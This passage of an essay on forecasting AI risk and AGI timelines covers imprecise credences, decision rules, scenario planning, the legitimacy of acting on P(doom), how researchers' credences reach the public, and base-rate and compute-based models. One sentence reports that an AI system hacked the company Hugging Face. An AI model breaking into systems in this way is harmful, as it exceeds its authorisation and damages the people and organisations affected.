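This assumes that the members agree about what the evidence means. Suppose two members both start at 10%. One thinks a piece of news has a 60% chance of appearing if the disaster is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't, and the other thinks the reverse. If the news appears, the first moves to 25% and the second to about 4%. If it doesn't, the first moves to about 5% and the second to about 18%. The person's credence widens from a single number to a range whether or not the news appears. Philosophers call this "dilation", and some think it shows that something is wrong with imprecise probabilities,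 since she can predict that looking at the evidence will leave her less certain. But dilation describes the AI debate fairly well, since the two sides can read the same news in opposite ways.

### Choosing when the members disagree

A person with a range of probabilities needs a rule for cases where different probabilities in the range favour different options. One rule is to find each option's largest expected loss across the range and choose the option for which that loss is smallest. In this example, taking the precaution means a loss of 1 at every probability in the range. Without it, the expected loss is 4 at the highest probability, 20%, so the rule favours taking it. She therefore acts exactly as if her probability were 20%.

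The rule doesn't always favour caution. Suppose the precaution is a halt to AI development, and the members also disagree about its side effects, so that their expected losses from a halt range from 0.5 to 6. The worst expected loss is then 6 for a halt and 4 for carrying on, so the rule favours carrying on.

The most extreme member has a great deal of influence under this rule. Someone who adds a member that gives the disaster a 95% probability should, according to the rule, pay up to 19 to prevent it. Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin reduce this problem by counting only the members that are reliable enough, but then someone has to judge which members qualify.

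Elga's objection applies to many rules of this kind. Suppose a person's probability for AGI by 2035 is the range from 10% to 80%, and someone offers her two bets, one after the other. She knows in advance that both are coming, and she learns nothing about AI in between:

- Bet A loses $10 if AGI arrives by 2035 and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives by 2035 and loses $10 if it doesn't.

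If she takes both bets, she gains $5 whatever happens. Anyone with a single probability will take at least one, since Bet A is attractive below 60% and Bet B above 40%. But at worst, Bet A has an expected loss of $5 (from the member at 80%) and Bet B has an expected loss of $7.50 (from the member at 10%). If she applies the worst-member rule to each bet separately, she turns down both and gives up a certain $5. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do this.

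She can avoid the mistake by looking ahead. If she has already taken Bet A, she will take Bet B too, because that gives her a certain $5, while refusing it leaves her with a bet that her most pessimistic member dislikes. If she has refused Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B. So when someone offers her Bet A, she is choosing between $5 and nothing, and under the worst-member rule she should take it. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and others pointed out that some rules for imprecise probabilities do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in a correction to his paper. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, go further and argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. They think a rule can be reasonable even if it permits her to refuse both bets.

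The objection is still a useful warning for governments, which often divide decisions among departments. Suppose one ministry is considering a programme with the payoffs of Bet A, and another a programme with the payoffs of Bet B. If each judges its own programme by the worst case, both programmes will be rejected, even though together they were certain to help.

Elga also considers a rule that uses the middle of the range. A person whose range is 10% to 80% would bet as if her probability were 45%, paying up to $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. Elga objects that if her evidence can't justify a probability of exactly 45%, it can't justify a price of exactly $45 either. To avoid this problem, Lennertz suggests in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* that when she has to act, she can accept a single probability for that decision, much as people accept other assumptions they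 don't fully believe. A minister could then plan on a 5% risk without believing that 5% was better supported than 3%. But the number she accepts will often determine what she does, and she will have to explain why she chose it.

### Where the range comes from

A person who wants to assume nothing might start with every probability from 0 to 1, but then she will never learn anything. Suppose she finds evidence that is a thousand times as likely if a disaster is coming as if it isn't. A starting probability of 1% rises to 91%, but one in a million rises only to about 0.1%, and her range includes even lower starting probabilities. Every probability between 0 and 1 still follows from some starting probability, so her range is unchanged. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

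Joyce answers, as Vallinder reports, that the evidence should determine the range. The set should contain all and only the credence functions compatible with the evidence. Joyce accepts that if the evidence is so poor that it rules out almost nothing, the range may stay wide whatever happens next. For example, if someone knows nothing about a coin's bias and includes every possible opinion about it, her range for the next toss won't narrow however many tosses she watches.

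In everyday cases, the evidence can rule out many probability estimates. Vallinder has a friend who loves spicy food and has eaten phaal, an extremely hot curry, with him a few times in the past year. It would be unreasonable to put the chance that the friend will have phaal for dinner tonight at 0.1% or at 90%, even though nobody has calculated the odds.

But Vallinder thinks Joyce has conceded too much. If a person must include every credence function that her evidence doesn't rule out, before she has any evidence she must include nearly all of them, and almost none of her beliefs will ever become more precise. To avoid this, she has to leave some out without evidence against them. Her starting set is then largely a personal choice, and she has lost much of her advantage over a Bayesian who chooses a single number. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that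 this inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. The range of 1% to 20%, for instance, moves with the evidence because both of its ends do, though someone still has to choose those ends.

The choice of range matters a great deal for AI. In the 2022 tournament on existential risk, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If a government used this range instead of 1% to 20%, the expected loss at the lowest probability would be only 0.05, so the precaution that costs 0.1 would no longer be worth taking at every probability in the range. If the range also included Marc Andreessen's 0%, no precaution that costs anything would meet that standard.

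A Bayesian can also ask why uncertainty about the probability should stop at a range. If 10% is too precise, then a range of exactly 1% to 20% is too precise as well, and perhaps a forecaster needs a range of ranges. She could instead give each probability in the range a weight and take the average, which is 10.5% if the weights are equal. One advantage of returning to a single number is that, as Carr (2019) notes, philosophers already have well-understood rules for how single credences should fit together, respond to evidence and guide choices.

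The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises using only as much complexity as the problem needs. For example, the Moon's gravity matters when predicting the tides but can be ignored when aiming a cannon. This sensible advice suggests using a range when different values within it would lead to different decisions. If every figure from 1% to 20% leads to the same action, a single number would do just as well.

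However, ranges don't make forecasts easier to test. Mathematicians have proved that no scoring rule that grades a range with a single number can be strictly proper, so forecasters can't be sure of doing best by reporting the range they believe. They may hedge by reporting a wider one. No outcome can count against a forecast of "between 0% and 100%", but such a forecast gives its audience no information.

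### Planning for several futures

Planners who use robust decision-making don't begin by asking which future is most likely. They compare how each option would turn out in several futures and look for one that does reasonably well in all of them. Suppose a government has three options and considers three scenarios, and estimates the total loss in each case, including the cost of the option itself:

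| Option | AGI by 2030 | AGI around 2050 | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measures | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Institute to test AI models | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Strict limits on new models | 7 | 8 | 8 |

A common method is to compare each option with the best one in each scenario. The testing institute is never more than 3 worse than the best option. Strict limits are up to 8 worse, and doing nothing is up to 13 worse, so the institute is the robust choice. A government that looked only at the largest possible loss would have chosen strict limits.

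The method uses no probabilities, but we can work out which probabilities would support the same choice. The institute has the lowest expected loss for anyone who gives AGI by 2030 less than a two-thirds chance and a stall less than a three-quarters chance. People who disagree strongly about timelines can therefore agree on the institute.

Sarma and colleagues recommend this approach for AGI. They compare it to military planning, where officials prepare for a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They think investments in technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and ways to track their progress would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies make sense only on some timelines, such as aggressive near-term safety requirements if AGI is close, or waiting to see how jobs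 change if it isn't.

Sarma and colleagues also suggest basing different policies on different kinds of evidence. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so security measures should respond to what AI can do, even before anyone sells it. Help for workers can respond to job losses as they appear, but the programmes take years to set up, so governments need to start in advance. Sarma and colleagues want officials to reconsider their assumptions when, for instance, AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or automate more than half of AI research. They don't want such thresholds to trigger fixed responses automatically. AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically after any of them.

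Forecasts still have a role in this approach because they help officials decide what to watch. Sarma and colleagues argue that forecasts would be more useful if they were conditional on policy. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether anything she does would change that chance.

Scenarios can also include details that a numerical forecast leaves out. In a *Financial Times* column in September 2026, the economist Tim Harford retold a story from Kees van der Heijden's book on scenario planning. Planners at a large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second, but hadn't thought seriously about whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Even a perfectly accurate forecast could have left the company making the wrong machines. Similarly, a government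 that knew exactly when AGI would arrive wouldn't know whether one company would control it or anyone could download it.

But the mainframe planners' mistake was to forecast the wrong quantity, and they could have put a probability on the spread of small computers. Scenarios and probabilities can also be used together, as they were in *AI 2027*.

Scenario planning also requires judgements of probability. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging. An alien invasion would be consequential and challenging, but planners leave it out because they think it too improbable. Anyone who thinks extinction from AI is equally improbable will want to leave that out too.

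Sarma and colleagues also concede that planners who think only about catastrophes can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. The harm from preparing too much is harder to see. For example, rules that are expensive to follow favour large companies over new ones, and nobody can count the inventions that people never tried to make.

Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years, and Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their recommended preparations might not be ready by then. They conclude that governments should start immediately and favour measures they can carry out quickly. But a quick measure may be worse than a slow one if there turns out to be plenty of time, so a government has to judge how likely the short timelines are to choose between them.

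### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor's case against using P(doom) in policy is partly about political legitimacy. Someone who offers odds on a horse race doesn't owe anyone an explanation, because people can ignore the odds, but a government that acts on a probability owes one because people have to live with the result. Since a state owes people good reasons for limiting their freedom, Narayanan and Kapoor hold that officials must be able to explain the figure to the public, and that the explanation has to come from the forecaster.

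Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls much more on some people than on others. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. The companies and users who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger, and "an expert thinks the risk is 10%" would be a poor explanation. In the preface to the October 2026 reissue, Narayanan and Kapoor say they mainly hope policymakers will recognise that these risk estimates, unlike almost every other quantitative forecast people encounter, don't come from a validated method.

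Some forecasters reply that officials should pay less attention to the exact P(doom) than to the events that might lead to a catastrophe, and that estimating the probability of those events is useful. In December 2021, Metaculus forecasters together gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by late January and reached 70% on 11 February, while news outlets were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. A government that followed the forecast would have had a clear signal that the danger was growing. This example supports using probabilities to forecast wars and cyberattacks, but the question was settled within three months, whereas nobody could check whether forecasters were right to raise P(doom) from 34% to 70%.

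The same forecasters also make a better argument, about priorities. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids well, and that risk is very low. If governments acted only on well-founded probabilities, they would spend money on asteroids and neglect dangers that may be much larger but are harder to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that they support AI policies that would help even if the risk of extinction is negligible. But that standard would exclude any measure that is worthwhile only if the risk is at least 1%, however cheap the measure is.

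An imprecise probability offers a compromise. If even the lowest estimate in its range is high enough to justify a precaution, officials can defend that precaution to a sceptic without asking her to accept a higher one. Many of Sarma and colleagues' proposals can be defended this way, since testing AI systems and hiring experts costs public money but forbids very little. A ban on open models is much harder to defend this way, because it has large drawbacks and many reasonable people's estimates of the risk are low.

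The principle could also apply to risks that governments permit. If a government lets a company release a dangerous model, people who never agreed to the danger may be harmed. They could reasonably ask for an explanation too, and being told that nobody could calculate the probability would not satisfy them either.

### How the public hears a credence

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day his colleague Evan Hubinger posted about the chance that AI kills everyone: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. The CBS News headline left out "I personally think" and combined "more than 10% chance" with "could kill all humans", so a reader might wonder whether he meant the chance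 that AI will kill everyone or only the chance that it will be able to.

Harford thought the post might have attracted so much attention because an AI system had recently hacked the company Hugging Face. AI researchers had said similar things before, with less effect. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", but also that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate. Harford asked whether exchanging such figures was a good way to begin a serious conversation about AI or to avoid one.

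Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains why these statements cause so much confusion. Among people who often talk in probabilities, "I think there is a 20% chance" means roughly that something is unlikely but far from impossible. Most people usually see probabilities in weather forecasts, polls and surgeons' descriptions of an operation's risks, where someone has followed an established procedure, so they assume that an AI researcher has done the same. Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who says a client's investments have a 0.05% chance of being wiped out, and later admits that it was a guess. The client would be angry even if the adviser had sincerely believed it.

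Both sides are therefore partly right. A researcher who gives a credence isn't pretending to have a scientific model, but many listeners will reasonably believe she has one. She could prevent the misunderstanding by saying where the number came from.

Valentine suggests four ways to do better, none of them very satisfactory. A researcher can say that there are no good models, that experts disagree about basic assumptions, and that she would say 20% if she had to give a number. This is accurate, but people who quote her will usually drop the explanation. She can say "a small but serious chance", which loses the estimate. She can quote the median from a survey of researchers, which isn't her own view. Or she can decline to give a number because the uncertainty is too deep, and say only that the risk is high enough to be the top policy priority. Valentine thinks this last answer conveys hardly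 anything.

The first option seems best when the researcher has time to explain herself, as in testimony or a long interview. Quoting a survey could make the misunderstanding worse, because a median with error bars looks even more like a measurement of the risk, when it measures only researchers' opinions.

Hubinger's "more than 10%" was already a range of a sort, with a lower end but no upper end. The lower end is enough to justify any precaution worth taking at 10%. If he had said "between 10% and 40%", listeners would have known more about what he believed, but they might also have mistaken the range for a margin of error, like the one in an opinion poll.

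## Whether base rates can supply a starting probability

Bayes' rule revises a starting probability but doesn't supply it. Where similar cases exist, people usually start from a base rate, which is how often the event has happened in those cases. Nobody can count the civilisations that tried to build AGI and see how many succeeded. But even a forecaster who knows nothing about how AI works may know that researchers have been trying without success since the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that founded the field.

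### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 was initially equally likely. After N sunrises in a row, the probability of another is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then taking the fraction of successes, gives the same answer.

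Davidson (2021) applied this rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. Each year since 1956 counts as a trial, and by 2020 there had been 64 failures.

Suppose the unknown yearly chance of success is a number picked at random between 0 and 1. Each year gets its own random number from the same range and counts as a success if that number is lower than the original one. Researchers fail for 64 years in a row only if the original number is the lowest of 65, which has a probability of 1/65, and for 80 years only if it is the lowest of 81, which has a probability of 1/81. So if they have already failed for 64 years, the chance that they also fail for the next 16 is 1/81 divided by 1/65, or 65/81. The chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is therefore 16/81, about 20%.

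Davidson didn't believe the 20% figure. By the same rule, the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of building AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten. These figures also depend on the length of a trial. The ten-year chance rises to 99% with one trial a month and falls to 83% with one every two years. The rule also ignores what the researchers are trying to do, so in 2020 it would have given the same 20% chance to aliens landing if someone had been waiting for them since 1956.

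### Davidson's four inputs

Davidson kept the method but changed its inputs. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and was told once a year only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived. This person would still know that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year, so she would need a first-trial probability well below Laplace's 50%. Davidson's central choice is 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of trying.

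She also has to decide how firmly to hold that number, and Davidson expresses this firmness as a number of "virtual successes". *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report from Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, gives an example. A first-trial probability of 1/100 could stand for one imaginary success in 100 trials or for ten in 1,000. After 100 real failures, one in 100 becomes one in 200, but ten in 1,000 becomes ten in 1,100, or 1 in 110. Davidson thought a century of failure should lower the probability by more than that, and mostly used one virtual success.

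With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/N, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures is:

*m* / (N + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2, which gives 16/81 again. If N is 300, the result is 16/379, or about 4%. Changing N alone cuts the probability of AGI by 2036 to about a fifth of what it was.

The start date matters much less when the first-trial probability is low, because someone who expected AGI to be very hard isn't much surprised by a few more decades of failure. Someone could start counting in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, or in 1650, when philosophers began trying to represent reasoning with symbols. Under Laplace's rule, starting in 2000 raises the probability from 20% to 43%. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 raises it only from 4.2% to 4.8%,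 and starting in 1650 lowers it to 2.3%.

The last input is the definition of a trial. Davidson could count each 1% increase in the total work AI researchers had ever done, instead of each year. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while American research as a whole had grown by about 4.3%, so a year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become about 159, the 16 years to 2036 become about 40, and the formula gives 40/498, or 8%. He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Computation was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so the 16 years would contain many more trials. This gave about 15%, partly because he also put some weight on a later start date.

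His central estimate gives equal initial weight to the three ways of counting and 10% to the possibility that AGI can't be built at all. He then adjusts the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020, which takes the most weight from the versions that made early success likely. This gives an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, though other plausible inputs give 1% to 18%. The probability by 2100 is 20%, which Karnofsky used as the starting point for his own higher estimate. According to Epoch AI, the probability reaches 10% around 2044.

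### Objections from a reviewer

An academic who reviewed the report before publication called it the most serious attempt at the question they had seen, but wouldn't have bet money on its answer. Ten clever people would probably think of relevant factors that Davidson had missed. The yearly chance of success could also change, since a government might turn against AI research, or a country might attack a rival close to AGI. If AGI needs three breakthroughs, a forecaster should recalculate after each one.

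Davidson tested a version of the last point by supposing that AGI requires several separate achievements, each with its own unknown difficulty, and that the chance of completing them all within a century is still 25%. The probability of AGI by 2036 then rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and to 6.9% with a hundred. It rises because success in the early decades becomes less likely, which leaves more of the 25% for later. The calculation assumes only that at least one achievement was missing in 2020. Someone who knew that fifty were missing would get a much lower figure, but Davidson deliberately excluded that kind of knowledge.

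The reviewer's main complaint was that Davidson had averaged many priors into one number, which hides how little anyone knows. The reviewer preferred to keep the whole weighted set and, as in robust decision-making, choose the action with the smallest worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall from the best option. Davidson replied with an example in which four of five equally weighted priors put AGI far off and one puts it near. Investing in safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far, and not investing is worth 1 either way. On average, investing is worth 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But not investing risks a regret of 2, while investing risks a regret of 1, so someone following the reviewer's rule does. Davidson left the choice between these rules to later work. The average is enough for someone who only wants a probability, but its accuracy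 depends on the priors used.

### What the prior implies at the end of 2026

Davidson calculated that his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 should fall from 8% to 4.6% if AGI hadn't arrived by 2025. In the simplest version of his model, each calendar year is a trial, and the first has a 1/300 chance of success. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, the chance of it arriving by the end of 2036 is 10/379, or 2.6%, down from 4.2% at the end of 2020. Nearly all of that fall comes from having ten years left instead of 16, since six more years without AGI reduce the chance of success in the next year only from 1/364 to 1/370.

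The prior ignores everything that AI systems can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made the near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were so far from AGI. As of late 2026, the omission probably makes them too low, because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. Davidson also warned that such a prior isn't much use when people can measure their progress towards a goal or identify clear precursors to it. AI that helps to build better AI is a plausible precursor of AGI, so the prior is now mainly of historical interest as a forecast. It is still useful for seeing how much evidence a high probability of AGI requires.

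### Which cases count as similar

Davidson arrived at 1/300 by comparing AGI with four sets of past or present cases. For each set, the last column below shows the probability of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, under his formula.

| Cases | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a research field was trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50 | 0.5% to 12% |
| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 9% |
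| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 8% |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6% |

The choice between them is an example of the reference class problem, which philosophers have discussed since the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die within ten years. Smokers her age die at a different rate from marathon runners her age. The insurer could look only at smokers who run marathons, but there may be too few of them to give a reliable rate. If it keeps adding facts about her, the class will eventually contain only her.

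Critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor use the reference class problem against probabilities of AI catastrophe, but it also affects forecasts outside AI. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek, who later reviewed Davidson's report, argues that it affects every main interpretation of probability. For a frequentist, the probability of an event depends on the class she puts it in, and for someone who treats equally possible cases as equally likely, it depends on how she divides the cases. A subjectivist can avoid the problem by allowing any coherent credence, but then her theory gives her no guidance about which to hold. If she adds a rule that credences should match known frequencies, she has to say which frequencies. Hájek concludes that probabilities are fundamentally conditional, so there is one probability of death given that someone smokes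 and another given that she runs marathons. He accepts that this doesn't settle which one to act on.

Forecasters reply that they don't have to choose a single reference class. Davidson weighted each class by how relevant he thought it was, and hoped that several weak arguments would together narrow the range. This is sensible, and the insurer would do the same. But the class with the best data, mathematical conjectures, was the one he considered least informative about AGI. The research group AI Impacts had worked out how often people solve conjectures, but they are no longer resolved at a steady human pace because AI systems now prove some of them.

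Davidson gave most weight to the ambitious technologies, for which he listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years. A list of successes leaves out failures such as the centuries-long attempt to turn lead into gold. Davidson tried to correct for this, but the size of the correction was a guess. That guess matters more than the table suggests, because the second and third classes set only upper limits. The main evidence for preferring a starting point of 1/300 to one of 1/10,000 is this list and the conjectures.

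Davidson described all four arguments as fairly weak and thought that people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more. He also suggested testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter in the twentieth century. Until someone does this, there is no record of whether forecasters who weigh reference classes this way are well calibrated.

### How ignorance divides the possibilities

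A forecaster might try to avoid choosing cases by treating every possibility as equally likely, which philosophers call the principle of indifference. Laplace relied on it when he assumed that every value of the daily chance of a sunrise was equally likely, and so did Scott Alexander when he suggested a probability of 50% for someone who knew nothing.

As with the urn of unknown colours, the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, give the example of a 20-sided die that someone has weighted in an unknown way. If the possibilities are "20" and "not 20", the chance of rolling a 20 is 50%. If they are the 20 faces, it is 5%. Most people would choose 5%, and their reason is that they know dice have similar faces and that nothing singles out the face marked 20. Someone who knew nothing about dice would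 not have this reason.

We have no basis for dividing the future of AI into equally likely outcomes. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list 20 ways for transformative AGI not to arrive by 2043, such as war over Taiwan or a shortage of chips, and two ways for it to arrive. Counting all 22 equally gives AGI a 2/22, or 9%, chance of arriving by then. They admit that if they had listed two failures and 20 successes, they would have got 91%. They still think AGI is more like one face of a die than like a coin toss, because there are so many ways to fail. But anyone can split an outcome into more pieces by adding details, and doing so doesn't make the outcome more likely.

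Laplace's rule can produce contradictory probabilities. Nobody had built AGI in the United States by 2020, so the rule gives about a 20% chance that someone will build the first AGI there by 2036. It gives the same chance for each of China, France, Brazil, Japan and Kenya. Those six probabilities add up to almost 120%, though only one country can be first. A forecaster who accepted bets at all six probabilities could be made to lose money whatever happened, which is known as a Dutch book.

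These examples show that anyone who calls 50% or 9% neutral has already decided which possibilities to treat alike, and needs some knowledge of the subject to defend that decision. Either figure could still be right.

### Multiplying ten steps

For their actual forecast, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the question into steps instead of scenarios. They wrote their essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges gave AGI by 2043 probabilities ranging from about 10% to 45%. The contest's definition was more demanding than Davidson's. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took it to mean that AI must do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at a cost of no more than $25 an hour, and that it must already be in use on a large scale. They estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded:

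| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power expands enormously | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
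| Economic depression doesn't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying the first five gives about 1%. The five possible derailments reduce this to 0.4%.

Breaking a question into steps is a standard method that works well when people can measure each step. An online shop can count how many visitors put something in their basket and how many of those go on to pay. Nobody has such counts for AGI, and small errors compound when a forecaster multiplies ten guesses. Ten steps at 60% each give a combined probability of 0.6%, while ten at 90% each give 35%.

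Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that any calculation of this kind is "almost fated to produce low odds". They said they had tried not to overlook alternative routes to AGI or treat the steps as unrelated. For instance, their 46% estimate for chips and power assumes a world already on its way to AGI, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise.

Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that the conditional probabilities were still too low. If researchers had invented algorithms for AGI that learned faster than people, those algorithms could help reduce costs and design robots, so success at one step should make the next much more likely. One critic noticed that the 70% for war depended heavily on Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. But by that step the calculation has already assumed an enormous expansion of chip production, much of it probably outside Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer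 and Sanders conceded that they might have relied too much on where companies make chips today.

Another critic said that the steps needn't all succeed. Suppose five independent quantities, such as the quality of algorithms and the supply of chips, each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is only 1/32. But if AGI depends on their total, a very good result for one can make up for a poor result for another. Very efficient algorithms, for example, would need fewer chips. The total may therefore have an even chance of being above its average.

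The calculation also included five events that could delay AGI and none that could bring it forward. A critic added an international race, a scientific breakthrough by an early and expensive AGI, and an investment boom, and gave each a 5% chance of putting the world back on track for AGI. This raised the total from 0.4% to about 14%, which suggests that the result mostly reflects which events are included. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that including such events was reasonable and would produce much higher numbers. But the 14% is no better founded than the 0.4%, because it comes almost entirely from three new guesses. If each guess were 1% instead, the total would be about 3%.

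The list helps to locate the disagreement. Someone who looks at the AI systems of 2026 and decides that the first three steps are certain, but keeps the other seven probabilities, gets about 10%. To go much higher, she has to argue that robots and chips will arrive faster, or that war and regulation are smaller obstacles. If she only cares about AI that can do any intellectual work, she can drop the robots and raise the estimate to 17%. Part of the gap between this forecast and shorter timelines therefore comes from disagreement about what AI has to do.

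### When the starting point matters

Evidence can make the choice of prior unimportant. Suppose someone rolls the weighted die 1,000 times and gets a 20 on 300 of them. A person who started at 50% with two imaginary rolls now puts the chance of a 20 at 301/1,002, and a person who started at 5% with twenty imaginary rolls puts it at 301/1,020. Both are close to 30%, even though the two people divided up the possibilities differently.

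The failure to build AGI since 1956 is a poor argument that it must be very far away. Davidson considered someone who gives equal initial weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. After 64 years without AGI, the weights are 7%, 36% and 56%. Those years count heavily against 1/10 but do little to distinguish 1/100 from 1/1,000, which give very different probabilities of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 1/300 with one virtual success gives the prior the weight of 300 imaginary years, compared with 64 real ones. Anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below 1% must have expected it to be extremely difficult before research began, or have other evidence.

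What AI systems can do is potentially much stronger evidence. If a forecaster thinks that systems like those of 2026 had a 60% chance of existing by now if AGI is coming by 2036, and a 20% chance otherwise, her likelihood ratio is 3. With 2% in place of 20%, it is 30. The table shows the probability of AGI by 2036 for three first-trial probabilities, counting 70 years of failure and then applying different likelihood ratios:

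| First-trial probability | No other evidence | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 30 | Ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 30% | 81% | 99% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 8% | 45% | 96% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.9% | 3% | 22% | 90% |

At a ratio of 3, the starting point still makes a tenfold difference. At 1,000, the starting point hardly matters, but that ratio is difficult to defend because it means that systems like today's would almost never appear unless AGI was at most a decade away. At 30, someone who started from 1/300 has nearly even odds, and the prior and the ratio both matter a great deal.

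A base rate can give a forecaster a defensible starting probability, to within a factor of ten or so, and keep her from treating a 50% chance of AGI as the default. She needs another source for the likelihood ratio. Whether today's systems are 3 or 30 times as likely if AGI is close as if it is not depends on how such systems might develop into AGI, and a count of past inventions contains no information about that.

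## Whether models of AI progress supply the missing mechanism

Astronomers can put a probability on a large asteroid impact because they know what causes one. Forecasters who want something similar for AI build models that derive a date from what they think drives progress, such as computing power, research effort and the length of the tasks AI can complete. These models are their main answer to critics who demand a mechanism. Each model combines measured quantities with the forecaster's guesses, and the date can depend mostly on the guesses.

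### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, forecast when transformative AI would arrive by estimating how many calculations training it would require and when someone would be able to afford them. Developers train modern AI systems by trial and error, which takes an enormous number of calculations, as Karnofsky explains in a summary of her method. Cotra counted these in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

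Nobody knew how many FLOP transformative AI would take, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. She started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* warns could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A person reaches the age of 32 after about a billion seconds, so growing up takes a brain about 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes this comparison and five others, which Cotra called anchors. She gave each one a weight:

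| Anchor | What training would have to match | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation of one brain from birth to age 32 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network about as powerful as a brain, which gets feedback within seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
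| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes of information | 10% |
| Evolution | The computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% |

Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six anchors were too low. The evolution anchor requires about 10⁴¹ FLOP, 10¹⁷ times as much as the lifetime anchor. She could not measure how likely each anchor was to be right, so the weights were her own judgement.

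Cotra then estimated how much computation developers would have by projecting how much money they would spend on training one system and how many FLOP each dollar would buy. She also projected algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in training methods that achieve the same performance with less computation. For each year, she added up the weights on the estimates of required computation that a developer could afford to meet. The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

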